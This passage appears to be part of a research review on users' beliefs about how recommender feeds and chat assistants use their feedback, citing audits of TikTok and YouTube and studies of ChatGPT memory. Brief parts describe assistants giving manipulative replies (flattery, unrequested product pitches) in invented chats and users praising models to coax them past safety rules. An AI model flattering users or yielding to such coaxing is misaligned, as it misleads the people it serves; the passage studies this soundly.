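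Even so, about 61% of participants had theories that the researchers judged malleable. One person's second arrangement had three times as many factors as the first. Another had stated a theory as fact, but called it a guess when challenged and then changed it. About 29% held on to their theories, and the researchers couldn't judge the rest. One person who held on rejected every new card because they trusted their own observations. People with rigid theories tended to have built them alone from what they saw on the platform.

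The first arrangement is closer to what guided the person's behaviour before the interview, while the second shows what they find plausible once somebody has suggested it. A researcher who keeps only the second will mistake beliefs that people picked up from the cards for beliefs they already held.

In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) replaced the cards with drawings, partly so that her own list of factors would not limit the answers. She gave 25 LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States a different task each week for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. In one task, they drew how their posts reached other people, and in another, they listed every change they had noticed on social platforms over the previous four years.

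All of them had noticed changes, but often couldn't tell what had caused them. A participant who was getting fewer reactions wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Changes to visible features were easier to notice. When DeVito asked specifically about changes to algorithms, slightly under half of the answers were about features. She counted any change that participants perceived, whether or not it had happened, because people adapt to what they think has changed. For the same reason, a measurement of b can go out of date when a company redesigns a menu, even if the ranking stays the same.

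### Surveys and levels of awareness

Interviews with 14 or 40 people can't establish how common a belief is. Surveys can reach far more people but usually provide less detail about each one. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. They then grouped the metaphors into a smaller number of underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together. They ran this analysis with 1,547 people and repeated it with another 1,597.

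Asking participants for a metaphor reveals much less to them than asking about ranking signals, and repeating the analysis on new people makes it less likely that the groups are accidents of one sample. But as DeVito points out, French and Hancock were more interested in feelings about platforms than in mechanisms. If someone describes the feed as a spy or a helpful assistant (both invented examples), the researcher learns something about trust, but not what that person expects to happen if they watch a cat video to the end.

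Researchers could ask about that directly in a survey, but the question is hard to word. Suppose they want to know whether people think likes affect their feeds. "What affects which videos you see?" will miss people who believe likes matter but don't think of them at that moment. "Does liking a video bring you more videos like it?" suggests the answer, much like one of DeVito and colleagues' extra cards. "How many more videos does a like bring you?" is the closest to b, but even people who have never had a number in mind will give one.

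Asking the open question before the closed one would help, as would including a made-up signal, such as the angle at which people hold their phones. If nearly as many people say the angle affects their feed as say likes do, the answers about likes are weak evidence of what they believe.

Many surveys measure only whether people know that an algorithm is at work. Even then, the result depends on what the researcher counts as awareness. All 25 of DeVito's participants had at least basic awareness, compared with 15 of the 40 in the study by Eslami and colleagues. Awareness may well have grown between the two studies, but the standards also differed. Eslami and colleagues looked for the specific knowledge that Facebook leaves out some friends' posts. DeVito's lowest level requires only a sense that something computational is having some effect, and one participant who reached it described the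 process as "internet magic". Her participants also had more reason than most to think about who sees their posts, since the wrong audience could expose them to harassment or worse.

DeVito distinguished three levels above basic awareness. At the first of these, people believe the algorithm has a particular effect, such as deciding the order of posts. At the next, they name several factors that it weighs. At the highest, they also explain how those factors fit together, and one participant drew a flowchart in which a post with a high rate of likes went to the top of the feed. The levels measure how elaborate a theory is, not whether it is correct, and two people at the same level can expect opposite things from a like. Researchers can therefore use an awareness score to identify users who have no dynamics belief, but not to determine b for the others.

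It can still show who is likely to be steering. DeVito mentions earlier research that found knowledge of algorithms varied with education, age and socioeconomic status. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, participants who knew about the filtering used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about 7 for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Having more friends or a longer history on Facebook made no noticeable difference.

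With 40 participants, these results are only suggestive, and for some of them causation could go in either direction. For instance, people who know about the filter have more reason to look for settings that change it. But if heavy users are still more aware of the filter than light users, the people who leave the most feedback are also the most able to steer their feeds. A recommender that learns from all clicks equally will then learn disproportionately from strategic users.

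### Searching as a signal to the feed

People usually search to find something, and apps like TikTok and Xiaohongshu show them results immediately. They may also believe that the search will change their feed later. This makes a search harder to interpret than a skip, because wanting to know something is enough reason to search, even for a person with no interest in the subject beyond that day.

Li and colleagues found that participants searched both to steer their feeds and to find information. Those who searched to steer their feeds thought that a search would bring them more posts on its subject, and some used this to get more variety. One woman searched for something unfamiliar to "override" the content that was filling her feed. She meant this as a complaint about the feed, but her search terms alone could not have shown that. Some participants searched for information they needed only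 once, and then found their feeds full of posts on the subject. The same woman had looked up exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious.

Vera and Ghosh heard similar stories about TikTok. One participant said a friend had borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos tagged "antibiotics" had appeared ever since. Another thought that a single search had determined their feed for five weeks, though they had expected the effect to be much shorter.

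A fan of the anime series *Haikyuu!!* made the opposite complaint to Li and colleagues. She had moved on to a different series and searched for it, but her feed was still full of *Haikyuu!!*. The two complaints are compatible if the system gives weight to repetition, since she had searched for the old series many times. They are also compatible if people mainly remember the times the feed annoyed them, which an interview can't rule out. Either way, people using the same search box can form opposite beliefs about how much a search affects their feed.

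These ideas could affect which searches people make. Suppose looking up antibiotics is worth 2 to someone in the cat-video formula. If they think the search has no effect on the feed, D is 2 and they make it 88% of the time. If they believe it will add three antibiotics videos to the next ten, each worth −1 to them, D falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and they search only 27% of the time. A platform that didn't account for this belief would conclude from the missing searches that the person has little need for the information.

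That example is hypothetical, but searching and steering a feed may increasingly overlap. Several participants in China relied less on search engines than they used to for everyday questions. One preferred Xiaohongshu to Baidu, a Chinese search engine, because Xiaohongshu's answers were more up to date. When people look things up in an app that also runs a feed, the app could treat each practical question as evidence of their tastes.

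### What the beliefs claim

Researchers have grouped beliefs by theme or by how elaborate they are. Sorting them by what users think an action does is more useful for interpreting feedback. One remark can express several of these beliefs. A user who says "That search took over my feed for five weeks" believes that searches affect the feed, that they bring more of the subject, that the effect is large and that it lasts.

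People are most definite about which actions count and in which direction. They describe strength through comparisons, such as watching one long video outweighing a single tap on "Not interested", and speed through anecdotes. These can put limits on b but don't determine its value. The formula doesn't cover beliefs about other people's feeds because it contains only one viewer.

| What the belief is about | Examples from participants | In the cat-video formula |
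|---|---|---|
| Which signals count | Letting a video loop by accident counts as interest (Vera and Ghosh); the app overhears what people say near the phone (Li and colleagues) | Whether b is zero for a given act |
| In which direction | Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts (Eslami and colleagues); a fast swipe brings fewer similar videos (Vera and Ghosh) | Whether b is positive or negative |
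| How strongly | Finishing one long video outweighs a single "Not interested" (Li and colleagues); one search outweighs a lack of interest in the videos that follow (Vera and Ghosh) | How large b is |
| How fast, and for how long | "Not interested" works gradually and needs repeating (Li and colleagues); a search affects the feed for five weeks (Vera and Ghosh) | Which of the n later slots change |
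| For whom | Many taps on "Not interested" could keep a post from people who need it (Li and colleagues); friends' viewing affects one's own feed (Vera and Ghosh) | Not included |

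## Checking beliefs about feeds against what the systems do

The TikTok user who blamed a single search for five weeks of unwanted videos may have been right. Interviewers can record that belief, but they can't tell whether it is mistaken without knowing how TikTok responded to the search.

Evidence about how a feed responds comes from three sources. Companies publish code and descriptions of their systems. Researchers audit feeds from outside, using test accounts or records that users donate. Researchers also run prediction tasks, in which they ask people to guess what a ranking algorithm will do. They build the algorithm themselves, so they know the right answers.

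### What companies disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. Platforms must say which criteria matter most and give reasons for their relative importance. But they don't have to publish the weights, or say how many more similar videos a user will see after watching one to the end. A disclosure can therefore show that a signal affects recommendations, and often in which direction, without showing how strongly or for how long.

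Companies' explanations can also be wrong. TikTok offers reasons for recommending particular videos, and Mousavi and colleagues compared these with what their test accounts had done. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that many of the reasons were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. Others referred to things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video, so a user who trusted them would get a false belief from the company.

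Official advice can be too vague to help. In 2020, TikTok told people that the best way to curate their feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app" (quoted in Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*). Users can learn from this that ordinary use shapes the feed, but not how to get fewer cat videos if they enjoy watching them.

Published code is more precise. The code X released in January 2026 supports the belief that likes count in its feed. To measure how much they count, someone would have to run the trained model on realistic histories with and without a like. They would also need to know that X was using the same model in its live feed.

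### How an audit isolates one signal

An algorithm audit gives a system chosen inputs over and over and compares the outputs. In a "sock puppet" audit, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes, the inputs come from fake users controlled by scripts. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran theirs in pairs. To find out what liking does, their method goes roughly as follows:

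1. Create two new accounts with the same language, location and browser settings.
2. Have both scroll through the same number of posts at the same time, spending equally long on each.
3. Have one account like certain posts, and change nothing else.
4. Measure how much the two feeds differ, and repeat this over about 20 sessions.
5. Run other pairs in which neither account likes anything, and see whether the feeds in the first pair differ by more than these do.

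The last step matters because even when both accounts behaved identically, between 66% and 70% of their posts differed. Someone who likes a video and then sees a new subject in their feed has no identical account to compare with, so they can easily credit the like with a change that would have happened anyway.

New accounts have no history, though, while the feed of someone who is tired of wedding videos has already adapted to that person. Kaplan and colleagues dealt with this by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent while videos played on one account, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and resent it to TikTok. The new account then had the same viewing history, although no videos had been played on it.

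To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. Researchers can have one clone skip videos and another press a button, then compare the effects on the same simulated user.

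The accounts in such audits behave much more consistently than people, and platforms try to remove them. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers break a platform's terms by running bots when they study systemic risks. TikTok still banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Donated records avoid these bans and show how real people behave, but researchers can't decide who likes what, so if people who like more videos have different feeds, the likes may not be the reason.

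### YouTube's controls in 2022

An older study, Ricks and McCrosky's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), combined real users with random assignment. It reported Mozilla's audit of YouTube, with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. According to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022), Mozilla collected the data between December 2021 and June 2022, and the data covered more than half a billion recommendations.

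The extension gave volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button. Mozilla randomly assigned them to five groups, which determined what the button sent to YouTube. For one group it sent nothing, which showed how often unwanted videos came back without any feedback. The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had rejected.

Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with sending no feedback. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

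YouTube replied that the report ignored how its systems work. In a statement that 9to5Google reproduced, the company said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of the buttons, but it means someone who presses "Not interested" on one diet video to stop all diet videos expects something YouTube never intended.

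Some users had the opposite belief. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and reports that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations at all. This was wrong too, since even the weakest controls had a small effect. A person who thinks "Dislike" does nothing has no reason to press it to change their feed, so a platform shouldn't take the absence of dislikes as contentment. (The volunteers had chosen to install an extension called RegretsReporter, and may have been unhappier with YouTube than most people. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical.)

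### Which actions move TikTok's feed

Audits of TikTok have disagreed about which actions affect the feed most. Boeker and Urman collected data on the TikTok website between June and August 2021 and found that following a creator had the strongest effect. Liking posts and watching them for longer came next, with effects so close that the paper's abstract ranks liking second and its results section ranks watching second.

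Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analysed histories donated by 347 TikTok users. They counted a recommendation as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. After allowing for links that would arise by chance, they estimated that TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos.

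Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the 40 users with the most personalised feeds and the 40 with the least. The first group liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the second, and 30% of their videos came from creators they followed, compared with 2%. The first group also watched slightly more of each video, on average 93% of its length compared with 84%. Both groups skipped videos within a second about equally often. The researchers concluded that following and liking were the main drivers of personalisation.

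This evidence is weaker than it looks. The more videos someone likes, the more likely a later video is to share a hashtag with one of them, so liking correlates with personalisation partly because of how the researchers defined personalisation. People may also like more videos because their feed already suits them.

Mosnar and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the TikTok website in January and February 2025 and found a different ranking of which actions most affected the feed. Watching now had the strongest effect and following creators the second strongest, while likes personalised the feed only when the account liked posts on consistent subjects. Watching a video four times had a much larger effect than watching it once, whereas the earlier audits had found little additional effect from watching more than 75% of a video.

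The likes in this audit may never have reached TikTok's recommender, so the results don't establish that TikTok had changed its algorithm. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of non-bot accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. A person who likes videos on a laptop may therefore be giving TikTok less feedback than they think.

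The methods also made a difference. Mosnar and colleagues noticed that some earlier bots had watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than the others. Their own results also changed depending on how they measured the similarity of two feeds. Because the earlier researchers had not released the videos their accounts were shown, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from TikTok's algorithm, the available videos or the audits.

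Most of these bots follow a fixed script, such as liking any post with a certain hashtag. *AutoLike* (2025) instead describes a tool that starts with a list of possible actions and learns from TikTok's responses which ones to take. This is closer to how a strategic user would behave, although mixing several actions makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one.

### Getting rid of a topic in TikTok's app

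Kaplan and colleagues tested the app itself, which has a "Not interested" button. In their main experiment, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed. It watched videos on the topic to the end and skipped everything else within two seconds. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were about it, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The counts were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

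The study then used clones of these accounts to test ways of getting rid of the topic. In a first test with cooking, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking for clones that kept watching cooking videos. The share was 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

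The researchers ran the full experiment 15 times, five for each topic. Both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed. The button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

Some of the clones then went back to watching the topic, while others kept rejecting it. Watching again brought back significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only five after "Not interested". Because these accounts had all started watching again, the results show that renewed interest can override earlier rejection, but not that the rejection wears off by itself.

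There are also two possible explanations for why the skipping clones saw less cooking. TikTok may treat a skip as dislike, or the clones may only have stopped giving it the full views that had been bringing more cooking. The difference doesn't matter to someone choosing between watching and swiping, but it does to someone who wants to know whether closing the app halfway through a video would work as well as swiping.

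An audit like this measures the effect of a habit, while b in the cat-video formula is the believed effect of a single view. Clones that kept watching saw an average of 61 cooking videos out of 200, and those that skipped saw 32, a difference of 29. If every view contributed equally, each would have added about half a cooking video. But the first few views could have caused most of the difference, in which case finishing one more video would hardly change how many cooking videos the feed showed.

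Few real users would reject every cooking video in a run of 200 videos. Real users also like, share and search, and may discover new interests that push the old topic out. Kaplan and colleagues therefore say that their results don't invalidate users' reports that the button failed, and that a statistically significant reduction may still be smaller than people expect.

### Predicting how a feed ranks posts

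In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could work out what an algorithm was doing if it never changed. They assigned 1,250 people in the United States to 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people for each.

Participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with the posts their algorithm ranked highly at the top and those it ranked very low at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time. They got feedback on their answers at first, and then predicted without it.

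The researchers' theory is that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind. Ranking by likes is available, but ranking by the proportion of commas in the punctuation isn't.
- It is compact, meaning that it amounts to a single idea. People can combine likes, replies and views into "engagement", but they can't easily combine engagement with toxicity and factual tone.
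- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the idea much as the person would. A model that often misjudges how caring a post is would fail this condition.

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the 20, so the two groups did not overlap. The table groups the algorithms by the conditions they met. Its last column shows a typical participant's estimated accuracy, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression, so its top figure differs slightly from the 85% average.

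| Conditions met | Algorithms | Example of what ranks highest | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | Most likes | 89% |
| Available and compact | 4 | Most likes, with random noise added | 58% |
| Available and aligned | 4 | Best writing or worst writing, depending on the number of likes | 53% |
| Compact and aligned | 4 | Most first-person pronouns | 58% |
| Available only | 2 | A mix of several conservative values | 49% |
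| Compact only | 2 | Relevance to winter, vaguely defined | 53% |
| Aligned only | 2 | A mix of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| None | 2 | The same mix, with random noise added | 48% |

Meeting two conditions was hardly better than meeting one. Participants did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality and badly when a simple program counted pronouns, so the system's complexity was not what made the task hard.

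Part of the gap comes from the study's design. The researchers made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody could predict, and they themselves decided which conditions each algorithm met. The results for the pronoun and comma algorithms are more convincing because those algorithms followed simple, consistent rules that most people still failed to find.

When people could not find the rule, they tended to guess that it was based on engagement. Among those whose algorithm had nothing to do with likes, replies or views, 44% thought that it did. Interviewees may often say that likes matter partly because every post shows a like count, which makes the idea easy to think of.

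Participants sometimes predicted a feed's ranking well with a wrong theory of how it worked. One put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the posts used for the likes algorithm, ranking by replies would have given the same answer every time, so a person could predict that feed perfectly while being wrong about which signal counted.

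All these participants predicted how posts would be ranked, which is different from predicting the effect of their own feedback. The algorithms weren't personalised, and the likes came from other people. Someone could get every answer right for the likes algorithm without knowing whether tapping "like" would change their own feed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether people can influence a feed in a particular way. This may well be harder than predicting a ranking, since a user has to notice a change over time among posts that would have varied anyway.

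### Common beliefs compared with the evidence

The table compares some common beliefs with these results. Each verdict applies only to the platform and date beside it. Kaplan and colleagues do not say when they ran their audit, so the rows based on it use its publication date.

| Belief | Platform and date | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" removes a topic | YouTube, December 2021 to June 2022 | Contradicted | It prevented 11% of bad recommendations (Mozilla) |
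| "Not interested" removes a topic | TikTok app, published May 2026 | Supported for cooking, if the user keeps pressing it | Cooking fell to about the level of a new account (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| "Not interested" removes a topic for good, whatever the user watches later | TikTok app, published May 2026 | Contradicted | The topic returned in 5 of 15 runs when accounts watched it again (Kaplan and colleagues) |
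| The controls do nothing | YouTube, December 2021 to June 2022 | Contradicted | They prevented between 11% and 43% of bad recommendations (Mozilla) |
| One's own likes matter most | TikTok website, June to August 2021 | Contradicted | Following had a stronger effect (Boeker and Urman) |
| One's own likes matter most | TikTok website, January to February 2025 | Unknown | Watching had a stronger effect, but TikTok may not have counted the likes (Mosnar and colleagues) |
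| One's own likes matter most | X, January 2026 | Unknown | Likes are an input, but their effect depends on the trained model |
| Skipping counts | TikTok app, published May 2026 | Supported, compared with watching to the end | 16% of videos were about cooking, against 30.5% (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| One search floods the feed | TikTok app, published May 2026 | Unknown | The accounts searched, but also watched many videos on the topic (Kaplan and colleagues) |

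The belief that searching for a topic brings more of it into the feed is the easiest to overrate. In the audit, feeds filled up with cooking after a search for cooking, as users describe, but the accounts had also watched 25 search results and every cooking video in the feed, and nobody has separated these effects. Cloning can't yet separate them because it copies views from the feed but not searches. A direct test would have one of two similar accounts make a single search and watch none of the results, then compare the two feeds over five weeks.

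A correct belief about a feed can also become outdated. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman saw sudden drops in the difference between their paired feeds, usually around the weekend. They suspected software updates and adjusted their figures to smooth out the drops. If they were right, TikTok's feed changed repeatedly during a study of less than two months. The available videos also change, for instance during an election, so the same algorithm can respond to the same behaviour with a different feed.

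The age of an account may matter as well. In the 2025 audit, accounts that liked videos on their chosen subjects at first saw fewer of them than accounts that only watched. After about 1,000 videos, their share rose sharply and became the higher of the two. If the likes were reaching TikTok at all, a new user who decided that liking was useless would have been right at first and wrong later. The subject matters too. When accounts started watching a subject again after skipping it, cooking videos came back in all five runs but sports betting videos in only two.

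To call someone's feedback misinformed, a researcher therefore needs an audit of the same app that the person's belief is about. Li and colleagues' participants thought they had to repeat "Not interested", but they were describing Chinese apps such as Douyin in 2022 and 2023. ByteDance owns both Douyin and TikTok but runs them as separate apps for different countries, so an audit of TikTok can't show whether those participants were wrong.

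## What people believe about chat assistants, and how the assistants use feedback

A person who types "shorter, please" to ChatGPT may expect a shorter reply now, shorter replies in all their later chats, or shorter replies for everyone. These are separate beliefs about how ChatGPT uses the message, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

Researchers know much less about what people believe about chat assistants than about what they believe about feeds. They have interviewed feed users for more than a decade, surveyed thousands of them and used audits to check some of these users' beliefs. For assistants, the most direct evidence comes from two interview studies with 18 and 34 participants, all under 30. Neither study asked what people think a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does.

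### Four ways a message can affect later replies

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory in a chat assistant. Training stores information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives with each new message, including the conversation so far, up to a maximum length. The company can also keep notes, profiles and logs outside the model, and its software can add some of them to the context of later chats.

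When a user writes "Shorter, please", the model receives that request again with every later message in the same chat, so it can keep following it without any training. The request affects the user's other chats only if the assistant also saves a note. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may save details that could be useful later "without you needing to ask".

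Training on conversations or ratings is slower and can affect everyone. Users notice no difference until the company releases a retrained model, so this training would not make the next reply shorter.

People can mistake one kind of memory for all of an assistant's memory. One of the six misconceptions Lin lists has two opposite forms: that an assistant learns from every chat and remembers everything about its user, and that it remembers nothing. The second is roughly true of the model's weights during ordinary use, but false of saved notes. The other misconceptions are that language models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only copy their training data, that training them to behave well adds a removable filter to a neutral core, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin based the list on how the systems work and on public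 and scientific debate, so it identifies possible mistakes but doesn't measure how many users make them.

### What people think happens to their chats

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them in technical fields, about ChatGPT's memory. They found four mental models, but didn't report how many people held each one.

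Some participants thought that memory lasts only as long as the chat. One said it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". This is a good description of the context, but it leaves out the notes that ChatGPT saves for other chats. It was also true of earlier assistants, which carried nothing over, so some people may have learned it correctly and then missed the change. (The study lists which assistants each participant had used, but not whether they had memory switched on, so the belief may even have been true for some of them.)

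Others thought that memory works by training the model on their chats. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat this as a misunderstanding of memory, but OpenAI does also train on chats, which a separate setting controls. Someone who confuses the two might turn off memory to keep a chat out of training and leave the training setting on.

Participants with more technical experience often described memory as selecting and summarising information. One imagined the assistant choosing the points it needed to remember and storing them separately, which is close to how ChatGPT saves notes. Other participants said they did not know how memory worked, and even one who did AI research had never used the feature.

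People who believe that an assistant's memory ends with the chat may open a new one when the assistant is stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the old chat's context. One participant found that the assistant kept changing their code to fit their first requirement, and had to "start a completely new environment". If ChatGPT had saved that requirement as a note, it could have repeated the mistake in the new chat, and a user with this belief would not know to look for the note.

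If the user leaves the old chat without complaining, the company's log of it looks the same as if they had got what they needed.

Participants also left information out of their messages. One filtered out significant personal data before typing, and another erased identifying details. Others would not share bank details, unpublished research or political views. They worried about leaks, scams and profiling as well as training, so the interviews don't show that any one belief caused the omissions. A model trained on these chats gets requests without some of the facts that would explain them.

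Zhang and colleagues argue that believing an assistant's memory is short-lived has the opposite effect, because people who expect it to forget will tell it more. This is plausible, but they did not compare how much people with different beliefs disclosed.

### What ChatGPT saves

Dash and colleagues could examine real memories because EU data protection law lets people request a copy of their data. Eighty regular ChatGPT users donated their histories, and 65 users' histories contained saved memories, 2,050 in total.

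Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without any request that the researchers detected. Their search for set phrases would miss a request like "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher. Someone who thinks ChatGPT remembers only what they ask it to is probably still wrong about most of what it saves. It would also be wrong to think that ChatGPT saves a note about everything, since even in the conversations where it saved something, only about one message in eleven led to a memory.

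The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o, rate how well each memory followed from what the user had written. Given the user's whole history, it rated 77% of memories as stating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with about 94% of the ratings. Some memories got low ratings because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have, so errors may be rarer than these figures suggest.

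ChatGPT saved the request "Give me bands like Nirvana" as the memory "User likes Nirvana." The request is weak evidence for this, since the user probably likes Nirvana but could have been making a playlist for someone else's party. Spotify has the same difficulty interpreting songs that parents play for their children. ChatGPT's users can read and delete the note if they know where to find it. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had switched memory on but never opened the page that lists saved memories.

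OpenAI's documentation may give users a mistaken belief about what ChatGPT saves. According to the documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet 35% of participants had health-related information in ChatGPT's memory. A few may have asked for this, but users who rely on the documentation could easily tell ChatGPT things they would not want it to keep.

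Dash and colleagues audited what ChatGPT stored, but didn't test how the notes changed later replies. A note such as "User likes Nirvana" might influence every music recommendation the person gets, or none. The researchers also didn't ask the 80 users what they thought ChatGPT was saving, so we don't know how many of them were mistaken.

### Correcting, praising and giving up

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used 11 invented chats to ask 34 people whether bad replies are worth complaining about. Each chat had a neutral reply and a manipulative one, which might contain unrequested product recommendations or exaggerated praise.

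Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them with its manipulative replies, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. Still others acknowledged that the system has no inner states but described its replies as if it cared or was disappointed.

Participants also disagreed about whether a user could do anything. One would tell the assistant that they didn't want to buy anything, and others would ask in advance for facts without flattery. Another said, "You can't change the model", and thought the only option was to stop using it. An ordinary user can't change the model's weights by complaining, but an instruction in the chat might still have worked. Shi and colleagues suggest that people's explanations influence how they respond. This is an interpretation of interviews in which people only described what they would do.

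Such beliefs could affect the data. For example, suppose two people get bad replies equally often. For each of them, typing a correction takes 1 unit of effort, and a good answer would be worth 4. The first person thinks a correction has a 50% chance of working, so the net benefit they expect from typing one is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. By the formula for the cat videos, they type a correction 73% of the time. The second person thinks the chance is only 10%, so they expect a net benefit of 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6 and type a correction 35% of the time. A company that used corrections to measure bad replies would wrongly conclude that the second person gets them about half as often.

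How well corrections really work depends on the model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers used a reward model, a program that scores replies, to compare the replies before and after a complaint.

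The second reply won 58% of the time in LMSYS, where just over half of the conversations used a weak model called Vicuna-13B, and 74% of the time in WildChat. Giving up on correcting the model was not a big mistake with Vicuna, but it would be with a better model.

People also use praise to influence an assistant. Liu and colleagues looked at the LMSYS prompts that led to praise and found many users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraging it to continue. These users presumably believed that praise would make the model more compliant. The researchers inferred this motive from the logs and did not test whether the praise worked.

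In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, which suggests that people were thanking the model for doing something difficult. But users can also say "great job" as a tactic, so a system that always treated praise as approval would be rewarded for some of the harmful replies that users had coaxed out of it.

### How each belief could change the data

The table distinguishes what researchers observed or participants told them from inferences made by the researchers or in the examples above. It also includes two possible beliefs about ratings, which the interviews did not cover.

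| Belief | Possible effect on the data | Observed or reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ends with the chat | Users abandon chats that go wrong, and disclose more | Opening new chats to reset the assistant (Zhang and colleagues) | Greater disclosure |
| Memory is training | Users leave out personal facts | Leaving out such facts (Zhang and colleagues) | That this belief is the reason |
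| Correcting the assistant is pointless | Users type fewer corrections and leave sooner | Saying they would leave, in response to invented chats (Shi and colleagues) | What they do in real chats |
| Praise makes the assistant comply | Praise follows harmful replies | Praise in chats where users sought such replies (Liu and colleagues) | What the users believed |
| A thumbs-down improves the next reply | Users rate when they could have typed a correction | Nothing | The belief and its effect |
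| Ratings do nothing | Unhappy users don't rate | Nothing | The belief and its effect |

### Whether typed replies are good training data

Most of these effects matter to a company only if it learns from what users type. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the user messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake with or without correcting it, or asked for something missing, such as a y-axis label on a plot.

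They then tested whether the content of these complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the chats, wrote new versions of the replies that users had complained about, once from the original request alone and once from the request and the complaint. The researchers trained smaller models on each set of replies and compared the results.

One of these models, Vicuna-7B, scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, when the WildChat replies it was trained on took account of the complaints (6.86, compared with 6.38 without them). On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, using the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows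 clear instructions less closely.

They call user feedback a noisy learning signal, but they didn't study users' beliefs, and the noise may not come from them. Users want different things, and the software that looked for feedback was unreliable, finding only about 36% of the feedback that people had marked in complete conversations.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests hide this. They took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the original replies with and without seeing the complaint. A large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

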